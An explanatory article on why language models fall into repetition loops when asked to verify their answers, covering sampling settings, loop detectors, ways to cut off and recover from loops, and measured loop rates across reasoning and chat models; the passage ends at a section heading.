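# Repetition loops when language models are asked to check their own answers

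## What a verification prompt asks for and what a loop looks like

A repetition loop is language model output that repeats the same content without progress until the response reaches its maximum length. A verification prompt is an instruction to check, reflect on or reconsider an answer the model has given or is about to give. Normally the model reviews the answer, confirms or corrects it, and stops, but sometimes the check turns into a loop.

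In an invented example, a user asks a model for 17 × 24, and the model correctly answers 408. The user then types "Verify your answer." The new response begins "Let me verify. 17 × 24 = 408. The answer is 408." The model repeats these three sentences roughly two hundred times, until the response reaches its limit of 4,096 tokens and breaks off at "Let me verify. 17 ×". It states the correct answer each time without redoing the multiplication.

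Nobody knows how often a request to verify causes a loop, because no published experiment seems to have varied only the verification instruction and counted the loops. Most measurements come from reasoning models, which developers train to write out their working at length (a chain of thought), usually with checks, before the answer. These models sometimes loop without being asked to check.

### How a response gets written, and how it ends

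A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far, including both the user's words and its own output, to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The scores are converted to probabilities, software called the sampler uses them to pick one token, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Generation stops when the sampler picks the vocabulary's end-of-response token or when the response reaches the token budget, the maximum number of tokens allowed in one response.

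Sebastian Raschka, who writes explanations of how language models work, notes that this procedure runs no check for repetition at the level of the paragraph. A loop therefore has to end the way any response ends. (Raschka also warns that a missing or wrong marker in the chat format can make a model write both sides of a conversation indefinitely. That is a fault in the set-up, and worth ruling out early.)

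Suppose the model in the example has just written "The answer is 408." The table gives invented probabilities for possible next tokens and the chance that the sampler picks each one under four settings.

| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Top-p 0.9, temperature 1 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let" (as in "Let me verify") | 48% | 64% | 50% | 100% |
| End of response | 32% | 28% | 33% | 0% |
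| "So" | 16% | 7% | 17% | 0% |
| "Wait" | 4% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so here it produces another "Let me verify" every time, even though the model assigns stopping a probability of almost one in three.

Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the model samples a token. If token i has the score u_i, its probability at temperature t is exp(u_i/t) divided by the sum of exp(u_j/t) over all tokens j. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lowering it to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so "Let", which was 12 times as likely as "Wait", becomes 144 times as likely. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

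Top-p sampling instead cuts off the unlikely end of the list. The sampler keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p, rescales their probabilities, and draws from them. In the table, "Let" and the end token add up to only 80%, so the sampler also keeps "So" and drops "Wait". *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method as nucleus sampling.

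Each copy in a loop becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one, and Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a repeated phrase rises with each repetition. This held for the vast majority of the phrases they tried, including ones sampled at random. A loop is therefore harder to escape than the initial probabilities suggest. If the probability of "Let" stayed at 0.48, the chance of drawing it at ten such points in a row at temperature 1 would be 0.48 to the tenth power, less than one in a thousand.

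The modern history of the problem also starts with their paper. They had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, write 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens each. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of these ended in a phrase repeated at least three times, compared with 0.28% of human texts and 0.36% of continuations sampled with top-p at 0.95. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that looping then became less severe as models grew and as the data for instruction tuning (training on requests paired with good responses) improved. It cites *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023), which found a strong correlation between degenerate text and repetition in the training data. Severe looping returned with reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues point to the new kind of training data, chains of thought full of backtracking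 and reflection, which give a model many ways to return to where it has already been. A verification prompt asks for the same backtracking and reflection, so it might also encourage looping, but so far this is only a suspicion.

### Four ways to ask for a check

The simplest way to ask a model to check its answer is to add a line to the original prompt. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide for users of its Claude models, suggests a line such as "Before you finish, verify your answer against" followed by the test criteria, and reports that this catches errors reliably, especially in coding and mathematics. The answer and the check are then part of the same response and share its token budget.

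A follow-up turn instead comes after the answer, as in the example with 408. A program can also send the follow-up automatically. Anthropic describes a chain in which the model writes a draft, reviews it against criteria and then refines it, with each step sent as a separate request. People use such schemes hoping that recognising a right answer is easier than producing one.

Checking its own answers mostly made GPT-4, a 2023 model, less accurate. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) gave it four sets of 100 puzzles and let it criticise and revise its solutions for up to 15 rounds. Accuracy fell from 5% to 3% on a number puzzle, from 16% to 2% on graph colouring, and from 4% to 0% on a disguised block-stacking task, but rose from 40% to 55% on the same block-stacking task without the disguise.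 When a conventional program judged the solutions correctly and told GPT-4 only that an answer was wrong, accuracy was higher in every set, at 36% on the number puzzle, 38% on graph colouring, 10% on disguised block-stacking and 60% on the undisguised version.

In a separate test of its judgement, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings. A checker that almost never accepts an answer has no natural point at which to end the loop, and in the experiment the surrounding program stopped it after 15 rounds. Within a single response, only the token budget would stop it. These error rates come from an old model and cannot be assumed to hold for current ones, but any model that cannot recognise when its answer is good enough would have the same difficulty.

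In a more elaborate method, the model writes its own verification questions. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which the model drafts a response, writes questions that test the facts in the draft, answers those questions, and uses the answers to write a final response. If the draft gives dates for the Mexican-American War, a question might ask when that war started and ended. The method is meant to replace a vague request to check with small questions, because the model tends to be more accurate when answering these than when writing the original passage.

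In the better variants, the model answers the verification questions without seeing the draft, because a model that can see its own false statement tends to repeat it. On 56 list questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", the share of correct names from Llama 65B was 0.17 without verification. It rose to 0.29 when the model wrote the verification questions and answers in one pass with the draft visible, and to 0.36 when it answered the questions in a separate prompt without the draft. Although copying an error once is not a loop, something similar goes wrong in the invented example, where 408 appears in the "check" because it was already in the text.

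The remaining method inserts a word into the model's reasoning instead of giving it an ordinary instruction. Reasoning models close their chain of thought with an end-of-thinking token. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, blocked that token and inserted "Wait" in its place, which forced the model to continue and, they hoped, to double-check itself. In their example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to finish. After the inserted "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets three. The technique raised accuracy from 50% to 57% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

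The gains flattened out by the sixth "Wait", and Muennighoff and colleagues warn that blocking the end token too often can lead the model into repetitive loops. This is about the most direct evidence in the literature that forced re-checking can cause loops, but it is weaker than it sounds. They report no loop rate, and their evaluations used greedy decoding unless they stated otherwise. Their method also combines a prompt to re-check with a block on the model's normal way of ending its reasoning, whereas a user who types "verify your answer" leaves the end token available.

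A later analysis, *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), found that adding "Wait" barely changed the answers to most problems, and that the models often repeated their previous responses. On some problems they alternated between answers.

### Verbatim loops, paraphrasing loops and redundant checking

The response about 408 is a verbatim loop, meaning that the same string of tokens recurs exactly. Real loops look much the same. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 models for long factual lists, such as all the episodes of the television series *The Wire*. After several hundred tokens of reasoning, the larger models sometimes began repeating a fragment like "S1E6: The Detail ... no." and continued until they reached the maximum length.

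In a paraphrasing loop, the wording or the numbers change, but the same step or doubt recurs. If the model had written "Let me verify", then "Just to be sure, let me go over that again", then "Actually, I should double-check the product", and continued like this until its budget ran out, it would have been just as stuck, even if no two sentences matched. The repeated part can also be longer than a sentence. Pipis and colleagues describe a small reasoning model, OpenThinker-3 1.5B, which was counting the arrangements of eight digits that are divisible by 22. Several times, it made the same mistake, reached the same contradiction and started the analysis over.

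A loop that repeats an idea in different words can turn into one that repeats the same text. On a different AIME problem, about pairing letters into two-letter words, the same model kept rederiving the fact that each word is a pair of letters in alphabetical order, without making progress. Later it began repeating one statement of that fact and never got out of the loop. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that sentences begin to repeat in meaning while their wording still differs, and that exact repetition follows. Checking only for identical text will therefore detect such a loop late.

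Redundant checking is a milder problem, in which the model keeps checking after it has reached its answer, adding nothing, but does eventually stop. Suppose the model works out 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 340 + 68 = 408. That is a real check, since it could have given a different result. If the model then does the same sum twice more, says that the answer is 408, and stops, the user has a complete response but has paid for some useless tokens. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* advises against instructions such as "double-check your answer" because Claude Opus 5 already checks its own work, so they add cost without improving the results. The guide does not describe these responses as endless.

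Redundant checking and a paraphrasing loop can look identical halfway through. If a response has confirmed the same product five times in five different phrasings by its two-thousandth token, a reader cannot be sure which it is. The definitions distinguish the two by whether the response ends by itself, which only becomes clear later.

Two groups use the popular name "doom loop" for different things. In Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, a July 2026 post from a company that trains small language models, a doom loop is verbatim repetition. The model emits a span, often something like "Wait, let me reconsider", and repeats it until it has filled its context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in. Lazaridis and colleagues call this a "tight loop" and use "doom looping" for self-correction that never converges, in which a model uses thousands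 of tokens revisiting a fact it cannot recall. In one of their runs, the model writes "I am looping" and then continues. Some of these runs end up repeating a short correction template word for word, but others keep rephrasing until they run out of tokens, and a detector built for exact repeats does not count those. The two groups' doom-loop rates therefore cannot be compared.

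## Recognising a loop and cutting it off

The easiest sign of a loop to check is the finish reason, a short code that model services usually return with a response to show why it stopped. On Google's Gemini service, for example, the code is MAX_TOKENS when the response reaches the token budget. If the response ended by itself, it was not a loop, and a program can accept it without further tests.

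Running out of tokens is much weaker evidence of a loop, because a long proof can run out too. Lazaridis and colleagues gave 400 prompts to Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, and only 95 of the responses ended by themselves. Their own repetition detector flagged 74 responses, and one from Liquid AI flagged 181. Even if the two detectors never flagged the same response, at least 50 responses ran out of tokens without either detector flagging them. Those could be paraphrasing loops or just long answers that needed more room, and someone would have to read them to find out.

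### Rules for repeated text

The simplest way to detect a loop from the text is to count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Pipis and colleagues classify a response as looping if any 30-gram appears in it at least 20 times. They use this threshold for reasoning models with a budget of 30,000 tokens, and lower it to 10 for ordinary chat models, whose responses are shorter.

In the invented response about 408, each copy of the three sentences takes about 20 tokens, so the same 30-gram repeats every 20 tokens. Its twentieth occurrence, which triggers the rule, ends about 410 tokens in, a tenth of the way through the budget. In general, a repeating unit of p tokens triggers the rule after 30 + 19p tokens. If a model keeps rewriting a 1,600-token analysis word for word, the rule would fire only after 30,430 tokens, which is more than the budget allows. The rule can also fire when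 nothing is wrong, because the copies need not be next to each other. A long report that prints the same 30-token table header 20 times and then ends properly would count as a loop.

Lazaridis and colleagues look only at the end of the output. Their detector reports a tight loop if a sequence of 5 to 40 tokens repeats verbatim at least three times there, which takes only about 60 tokens in the 408 example. A separate rule for lists removes the list markers, converts the text to lower case and evens out the spacing, then reports a loop if at least four consecutive lines are identical. This rule catches a failure they saw when they asked the smallest Gemma 4 model for the 88 constellations. The first 47 entries were mostly correct, but entries 48 to 88 were all "Volans", differing only in their numbers.

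They also checked the detector against human judgement, which few others have done. Reviewers who could not see the detector's results read 81 outputs and judged 44 of them repetitive. The detector flagged 36 of those 44 (a recall of 0.818) and 5 of the other 37, so 36 of its 41 flags were correct (a precision of 0.878). The reviewers' first judgements agreed on only 69 of the 81 outputs, so a perfect score is unrealistic. The sample deliberately included many loops. Loops are rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of the flags would be wrong there.

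The detector performs worst on the kind of text that a request to verify produces. In four of the five false alarms, the clean-up had emptied the lines of a structured check, and the detector counted them as identical list entries. All eight misses contained long repeated blocks of listing, restarting or verifying, which either exceeded 40 tokens or varied from copy to copy. Ignoring empty lines and allowing longer repeated blocks would probably help.

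On the same 81 outputs, Liquid AI's detector had a precision of 0.963 but a recall of only 0.591, mostly because it missed lists that had started repeating a single entry. It was less likely than the other detector to flag these outputs, but it flagged more than twice as many responses on the Qwen prompts, so which detector is stricter depends on the kind of loop.

Thresholds have to suit the task as well. Duan and colleagues count repeated digits as a loop when the length of the repeating unit times the number of repeats exceeds 500 tokens, because they say none of their problems needs more than 500 digits. But one of their printed sample problems asks for 700 decimal digits of the square root of 99,980,001. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros. If a model writes one digit per token, the rule would class that answer as a loop.

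### A loop in which only the number changes

*Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a developer's post on Google's AI forum, describes a loop that none of the exact rules above would detect. The developer sent the model hundreds of short programming problems, with temperature set to zero and the thinking level set to high. Between 3% and 5% of requests ran until they hit the token limit, whether it was 16,000 or 32,000.

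One of the problems asked for a function that flips every bit of a number except the first and the last. The model began to test its solution on specific values, writing "Wait, let's check n = 67108863… Correct." It then checked 67108864, 134217727 and 134217728 in the same words. These are the 26th and 27th powers of two and the numbers just below them, which are good places to look for a mistake in a function that works on bits, so each check is sensible on its own. But the checks kept coming out correct, and there was always a larger power of two to try next.

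The fixed wording between consecutive numbers is only about a dozen tokens long, so any 30 consecutive tokens include at least one whole number, and each number appears only once. As a result, no 30-gram repeats, and the output does not end in an exactly repeating sequence. The line rule also fails because it strips numbers only where they mark a list entry.

The remedy is to replace every run of digits with a placeholder before applying the rules. Each check then becomes "Wait, let's check n = #… Correct." and the copies match. One placeholder has to stand for the whole number, because replacing each digit separately would give different results for 67108864, which has eight digits, and 134217728, which has nine. The table shows roughly how many tokens of looping each rule needs, assuming 20 tokens per copy for 408 and 12 tokens per check for the Gemini loop after substitution.

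| Rule | "The answer is 408" | "Wait, let's check n = …" | The same doubt, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-gram, 20 times | 410 | never | never |
| Period of 5 to 40 tokens, 3 times at the end | 60 | never | never |
| 30-gram rule with placeholder | 410 | 260 | never |
| Period rule with placeholder | 60 | 36 | never |

Replacing numbers with a placeholder can cause false alarms, because a table of values, a long division or a legitimate run of ten test cases also turns into identical lines. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, so it would be prudent to require more than three repeats before flagging a loop, or to use the placeholder only on responses that have already run out of tokens.

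The developer also complained that part of the loop was returned as the answer. In the response shown in the post, the model had used 15,356 tokens for thinking and 640 for more of the loop, which the service counted as the answer. Together these almost exactly fill a 16,000-token limit. The service normally labels reasoning as "thought" so that programs can hide it, but this last piece had no label, so the developer's program treated an unfinished check as the final answer. A program that checked the finish reason first would have avoided this.

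A Google employee tried and failed to reproduce the loop, then asked for the exact prompt and settings. The developer posted some of them. Other users reported the same problem, and one added that the same prompt does not always cause it. The rate of 3% to 5% comes from one developer's count, made while sending more than a hundred requests at once. The case also does not show that a verification prompt caused the loops. The developer posted only the opening of the system message, and that part contains no instruction to check the answer.

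### When the wording changes too

To find a paraphrasing loop, a program has to compare meanings. The usual tool is an embedding model, which turns a passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. *Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) splits a chain of thought at its blank lines and flags a chunk if its similarity to any earlier chunk is at least 0.99, where 1 is the maximum. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly added 6,270 and 3,737 to get 10,007, got 9,997 when it checked the sum step by step, and then repeated the question of why the two results differed, in slightly different words each time.

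A threshold of 0.99 allows for small changes in wording but probably not for a real paraphrase. The method is also slow because the program has to compare each new chunk with all the earlier ones. Xie and colleagues considered it impractical to run while the model is writing.

Lowering the threshold on a general embedding model would not solve the problem, because two steps of a proof can be about the same thing and still make progress, and two steps can repeat the same check with hardly a word in common. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a small embedding model to separate steps that add something from steps that restate, rederive or loop. By default it compares each step only with the one before, which keeps it fast, but it might miss a loop in which a model alternates between two doubts.

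The harder problem is that repeated meaning is normal in reasoning models. Min and colleagues found that in five such models, 41% to 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the model had first reached its final answer. Much of this is rechecking and rephrasing, which a detector of repeated meaning should flag. But a flagged response can still end normally, so it may contain only redundant checking and not a loop. Counting every flagged response as a loop would greatly inflate the loop rate.

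Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, instead distinguish excessive reflection from persistent looping. In excessive reflection, the model keeps returning to similar issues after it has stopped making useful progress, and adds little new information. Persistent looping requires identical content, no real progress, and no natural end within the budget. These definitions are clear, but they put a response that paraphrases itself endlessly in the same category as one that rechecks a sum three times and stops. Someone paying for the tokens cares more about whether the response ended than whether the words were identical.

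### Warnings from inside the model

Anyone running the model on their own machines can also look at its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally for each token. These change when a loop starts (a later section explains why). Duan and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell looping text from normal text using only the hidden states, and in two models the classifiers were right more than 99% of the time.

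Recognising a loop that is already running is the easy part, however, since the text rules can do that too. Duan and colleagues also tried to predict loops of repeated sentences before the repetition began. For each sentence i, they average the hidden states in the model's last layer to get h_i and compute a score

x_i = w · h_i + b,

where the weights w and the constant b come from the trained classifier. A positive score suggests a loop. Single sentences often score high by accident, so they add the scores up with a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

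S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + x_i − r).

Here r is the average score in responses that do not loop. The sum S keeps falling back to zero in normal text but climbs when scores are persistently above r. The alarm goes off when S stays above a threshold h for p sentences in a row. Duan and colleagues set h at 1.2 to 1.5 times the highest S they had seen in normal responses, and p at 3 to 5, depending on the model.

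Suppose r is −1, h is 4 and p is 3, and seven sentences score −1.2, 0.5, −1.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 1. The sum after each sentence is then 0, 1.5, 1, 3, 5.5, 8.5 and 10.5. It passes the threshold at the fifth sentence, and the alarm is raised at the seventh. The isolated 0.5 near the start doesn't trigger the alarm because it raises the sum only to 1.5.

Across eight models, this method detected 64% to 76% of loops, on average 37 to 51 sentences (about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens) before the text began to repeat. It also wrongly flagged 24% to 34% of the responses that never looped. Without the requirement to stay above the threshold, it detected 72% to 86% of loops, but the false alarm rate rose to between 40% and 62%.

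These tests used roughly equal numbers of looping and normal responses, which makes the method look more useful than it would be in practice. For Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, the detection rate was 74% and the false alarm rate was 28%. If 5% of responses loop, then out of 1,000 responses the method would catch 37 of the 50 loops early but also interrupt 266 of the 950 normal responses, so only about one alarm in eight would be right. The true figure might be better, because the normal responses in the test came from problems chosen to provoke loops and may have come close to looping. Still, an alarm justifies watching a response more closely but not throwing it away.

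Xie and colleagues use hidden states to detect a loop soon after it starts. Their WordSaladChopper reads only the hidden state at the blank line that ends each chunk, which takes almost no extra computation, and a one-layer classifier uses it to score the chunk for repetition. They trained the classifier on chains of thought for 1,000 questions. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate that larger model's reasoning), it classified 88% to 94% of chunks correctly on most tests, with the exception of the 2025 AIME at temperature 0.6, where it classified 78% correctly.

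The program cuts the response after two repetitive chunks in a row, or after five if the chunks are shorter than ten tokens. It then adds the sentence "I can find a clearer solution if I focus on the core problem." and lets the model continue with a new budget, usually 4,000 tokens.

At temperature 0.6, the cut lowered accuracy when no continuation followed it. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the same 7B model scored 89.8% when left alone, 78.2% with the cut and no continuation, and 89.7% with the continuation. On MATH-500, which is harder, it scored 90.8%, 83.2% and 89.6%. If the program had cut only real loops, accuracy could hardly have fallen, because a response that loops until its budget runs out seldom gives an answer. The fall of more than 11 points on GSM8K means that at least 11% of responses were cut but would have been correct if left alone. Many of the supposed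 loops were therefore redundant checking, and the continuation recovered most of the lost accuracy.

Responses also shortened much more where loops are common. Across three models and three test sets, they became 25% to 57% shorter at temperature zero. At temperature 0.6, with AIME added as a fourth test set, they became 1% to 27% shorter.

### What to do at the cut

After cutting off a loop, a program can return an answer the model has already given, ask the model to conclude, or generate again from an earlier point. The choice depends on where the loop happened. If the user asked for the check in a follow-up turn, the original answer is still in the model's previous message, and the simplest option is to return it with a note that the check did not finish. If the answer and the check share one response, the program can search backwards from the start of the loop for the last complete answer.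 If a reasoning model loops before it has answered, there may be no answer to recover.

An answer recovered from a loop should be labelled "unverified", even if the loop repeated it two hundred times, as in the 408 example, because restating an answer does not test it.

A model's last answer can also be worse than an earlier one. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) made five models that can read images answer after every step of their reasoning, and compared these early answers with the final ones. On 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of open-ended questions, a model had the right answer at some point but ended with a wrong one. Some of those early answers may have been lucky guesses, although these should be more common with multiple choice, where the rate was lower. A program can't stop at the first correct answer without knowing which answer is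 correct, but it can detect that the last two complete answers disagree and regenerate instead of picking one.

Min and colleagues' program tests the answer before stopping the model. When their detector flags a repetitive step, the program asks the model for a trial answer, then asks again at the next flagged step. It stops the model only if the two answers agree, the model gave the first a probability above 0.98, and that probability has not dropped by more than 0.03. A looping model may never meet these conditions, so in responses longer than 50 steps, the program also stops the model after several repetitive steps in a row, provided that some trial answer has reached a probability of about 0.8.

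This cut token use by 26% on average across five models and five sets of problems, without lowering accuracy. A cruder method stops as soon as consecutive trial answers agree. It cut token use by 82% with the 7B DeepSeek model, but accuracy fell from 58% to 35%, so agreement between two early answers is evidently not enough reason to stop.

Asking the model to conclude is easier to implement. Duan and colleagues inserted "Conclude now and provide the answer." when they detected a loop, which took 3 repeats for sentence loops and 20 for digit loops. Depending on the model, 58% to 80% of digit loops then led to a finished chain of thought within 4,000 further tokens. For sentence loops, the 7B DeepSeek model finished in 80% of cases, and in 88% when the early warning triggered the instruction. These rates measure only whether the model stopped thinking, not whether its answer was right.

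If the program regenerates instead, it should go back to before the first copy, not just to where the detector fired, because any copies left in the text make another one more likely. It also has to change something else, because under greedy decoding the same model given the same text will normally write the same continuation, including the loop. Adding a new sentence at the cut can be enough, as WordSaladChopper shows, and so can switching to a different model. Pipis and colleagues took the text that OpenThinker-3 1.5B had written just before its loop about pairs of letters and had QwQ-32B, its larger teacher model, continue greedily from there. QwQ-32B did not loop and made substantial progress.

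The second attempt needs its own small budget, because Xie and colleagues found that some responses began to loop again after the rescue. If that happens, returning the unverified answer or an error is better than trying a third time.

Loops can use many tokens even when they are rare. Suppose a normal answer takes 500 tokens and 5% of runs loop until they fill a budget of 32,000. The mean length is then 0.95 × 500 + 0.05 × 32,000 = 475 + 1,600 = 2,075 tokens, about four times the normal length, and the loops account for 77% of all tokens generated. The median is still 500, so a developer who looks only at typical responses will not notice. Reducing the budget to 4,000 tokens lowers the mean to 675, but it also cuts off any non-looping answer longer than that. Using a detector that stops each loop at 1,000 tokens, then generating a fresh 500-token answer, lowers the mean to 550 and cuts off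 long answers only when the detector mistakes them for loops.

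## How often loops occur in different model families

Researchers have measured loop rates almost entirely on tasks without an added verification prompt. These rates are the baselines needed to judge whether a request to verify caused a loop. If a model already loops on 30% of problems of some kind, one loop after "verify your answer" is little evidence that the request caused it. In two of the studies below, some prompts did include an instruction to check, so their rates are less reliable as baselines.

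### Competition mathematics

In December 2025, Pipis and colleagues published a comparison of nine open reasoning models. They gave each model the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and collected 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures, with a limit of 30,000 tokens and no repetition penalty (a rule that lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared). The table shows the loop rates at temperature zero under their usual 30-gram rule. They later corrected an error in their experiments on an artificial task, which did not affect these rates.

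| Model | Teacher model | Loop rate |
|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | OpenAI o3-mini | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | OpenAI o3-mini | 45% |
| OpenThinker-3 1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker-3 7B | QwQ-32B | 10% |
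| QwQ-32B | – | 4% |

Most of the names include the model's size in billions of parameters. Within a family, larger models looped less, and OpenThinker-3 1.5B looped far more than its teacher, QwQ-32B. Size is not the only factor, since R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B looped more than twice as often as OpenThinker-3 1.5B, which is the same size, and R1-distilled Qwen 32B looped more than OpenThinker-3 7B.

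These rates are less precise than they would be with 1,200 independent responses per model. At temperature zero, the 20 responses to each problem should be nearly identical, because only small numerical differences between runs can make them diverge. The effective sample size is therefore closer to 60, the number of problems. QwQ-32B's rate would be about 4% if two or three problems looped every time. The gap between 4% and 30% is still too large to be chance, but the two Phi-4 models' rates are indistinguishable. The "plus" version had extra reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers), which evidently made little difference to looping.

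Pipis and colleagues also tested a few ordinary chat models. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B hardly looped, though the related reasoning models looped a lot. Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 1.5B looped, but less than the related reasoning models. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Qwen2.5-Math could generate at most 3,000 tokens and Phi-4 at most 14,000, so they had fewer tokens in which to start looping.

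Harder problems usually produced more loops. For each model, Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems by the model's accuracy at temperature 0.8, then took the 20 easiest and the 20 hardest. At temperature zero, OpenThinker-3 1.5B looped in 51% of responses to the hard problems and 13% of responses to the easy ones.

The Phi-4 reasoning models did the opposite and looped more on easy problems. When Pipis and colleagues read the responses, they found that Phi-4-reasoning often worked out the answer, began to present it, and then got stuck repeating sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text." Their preliminary explanation is that the model looped more on easy problems because it reached that stage more often. This behavior is the closest match in their data to the invented example about 408, where the model has a correct answer and cannot finish. Someone who asks for a check usually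 has an answer already, so a model like this may loop even when the question is easy.

The Qwen and OpenThinker models were also tested on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, to see whether the pattern was specific to mathematics. Smaller models again looped more, and student models looped more than their teacher.

In *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) examined only failed attempts at the 2025 AIME. They counted an attempt as a loop if the model repeatedly resumed from a point in its reasoning that it had already identified as wrong. Under greedy decoding, this happened in 83% of failed attempts by R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B, 52% by the 7B version and 44% by the 14B version. With top-p sampling, the rates were 48%, 38% and 28%. Larger models presumably also fail less often, so the decline would be steeper as a share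 of all attempts. Loops defined this way resemble failed checks more closely than exact repetition does, because the model has to identify a mistake and then return to it.

### Tasks that provoke loops

In January 2026, Duan and colleagues published LoopBench, a benchmark built to make models loop. It has 700 tasks in seven groups of 100, all generated with GPT-5. Three groups are long calculations: square roots, long division, and roots by Newton's method, which improves a guess step by step. One task asks for 1 ÷ 13,631 to 350 decimal places, with the remainder at every step. The other four groups require the model to keep track of many connected steps. They include the Tower of Hanoi (a puzzle about moving disks between rods), routes through a grid with obstacles, puzzles about who is lying, and puzzles in which logicians learn from each other's answers. A system message tells the model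 to be meticulous and not to skip steps.

The benchmark separates numerical loops, in which digits repeat, from statement loops, in which whole sentences repeat. The table gives the rates for some of the models. The open models ran with a temperature of 0.6, top-p of 0.9, top-k of 15 and a mild repetition penalty. The closed models ran with their default settings.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
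|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning** | | | |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 9.1% | 6.3% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 27.8% | 13.4% | 41.2% |
| **Instruction-tuned** | | | |
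| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.9% | 2.9% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19.0% | 0.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 24.8% | 0.6% | 25.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 25.0% | 0.0% | 25.0% |
| **Closed, with thinking on** | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 15.0% | 1.1% | 16.1% |

Numerical loops occurred in every type of model, at broadly similar rates in reasoning and instruction-tuned models. Statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. Their rate reached 44.86% in R1-distilled Qwen 7B but stayed below 1% in four of the five instruction-tuned models. A model that repeats a check in words would normally be counted as producing a statement loop, so the statement-loop rates are more relevant to verification prompts.

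Duan and colleagues also ran six commercial services with thinking switched on and off, which is a more controlled comparison than one between unrelated models. Statement loops were more common with thinking on in all six, though they remained very rare in the best models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each went from none to 0.29%, or two responses in 700. The largest increase was in Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, from 1.37% to 4.86%. Numerical loops became rarer with thinking on in five of the six services. The increase in statement loops fits the idea that self-checking encourages them, but thinking also makes responses longer, which gives any kind of loop more time to develop.

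These closed models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. The developer's figure of 3% to 5% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview is for a later model but a different kind of task, so it cannot show whether loops have become more or less common.

LoopBench rates are also a poor guide to how often models loop in ordinary use. R1-distilled Qwen 7B looped in 62% of LoopBench tasks, but with the same settings it looped on only two of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME and on 7.5% of 200 graduate-level questions from the SuperGPQA benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 did not loop on any of the AIME or SuperGPQA questions.

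LoopBench is also one of the two imperfect baselines. One sample puzzle, about 30 people who either lie or tell the truth, includes a verification prompt: the model must find every solution and "verify completely that every statement is consistent with its speaker's status". If the other 99 puzzles in the group use similar wording, a seventh of the benchmark includes such a prompt. The published rates pool all seven groups, so they cannot show whether these puzzles caused more statement loops than the other tasks. Even separate rates for each group wouldn't show whether the verification instruction caused the difference, because the puzzles differ from the other tasks in many other ways.

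### Does size matter?

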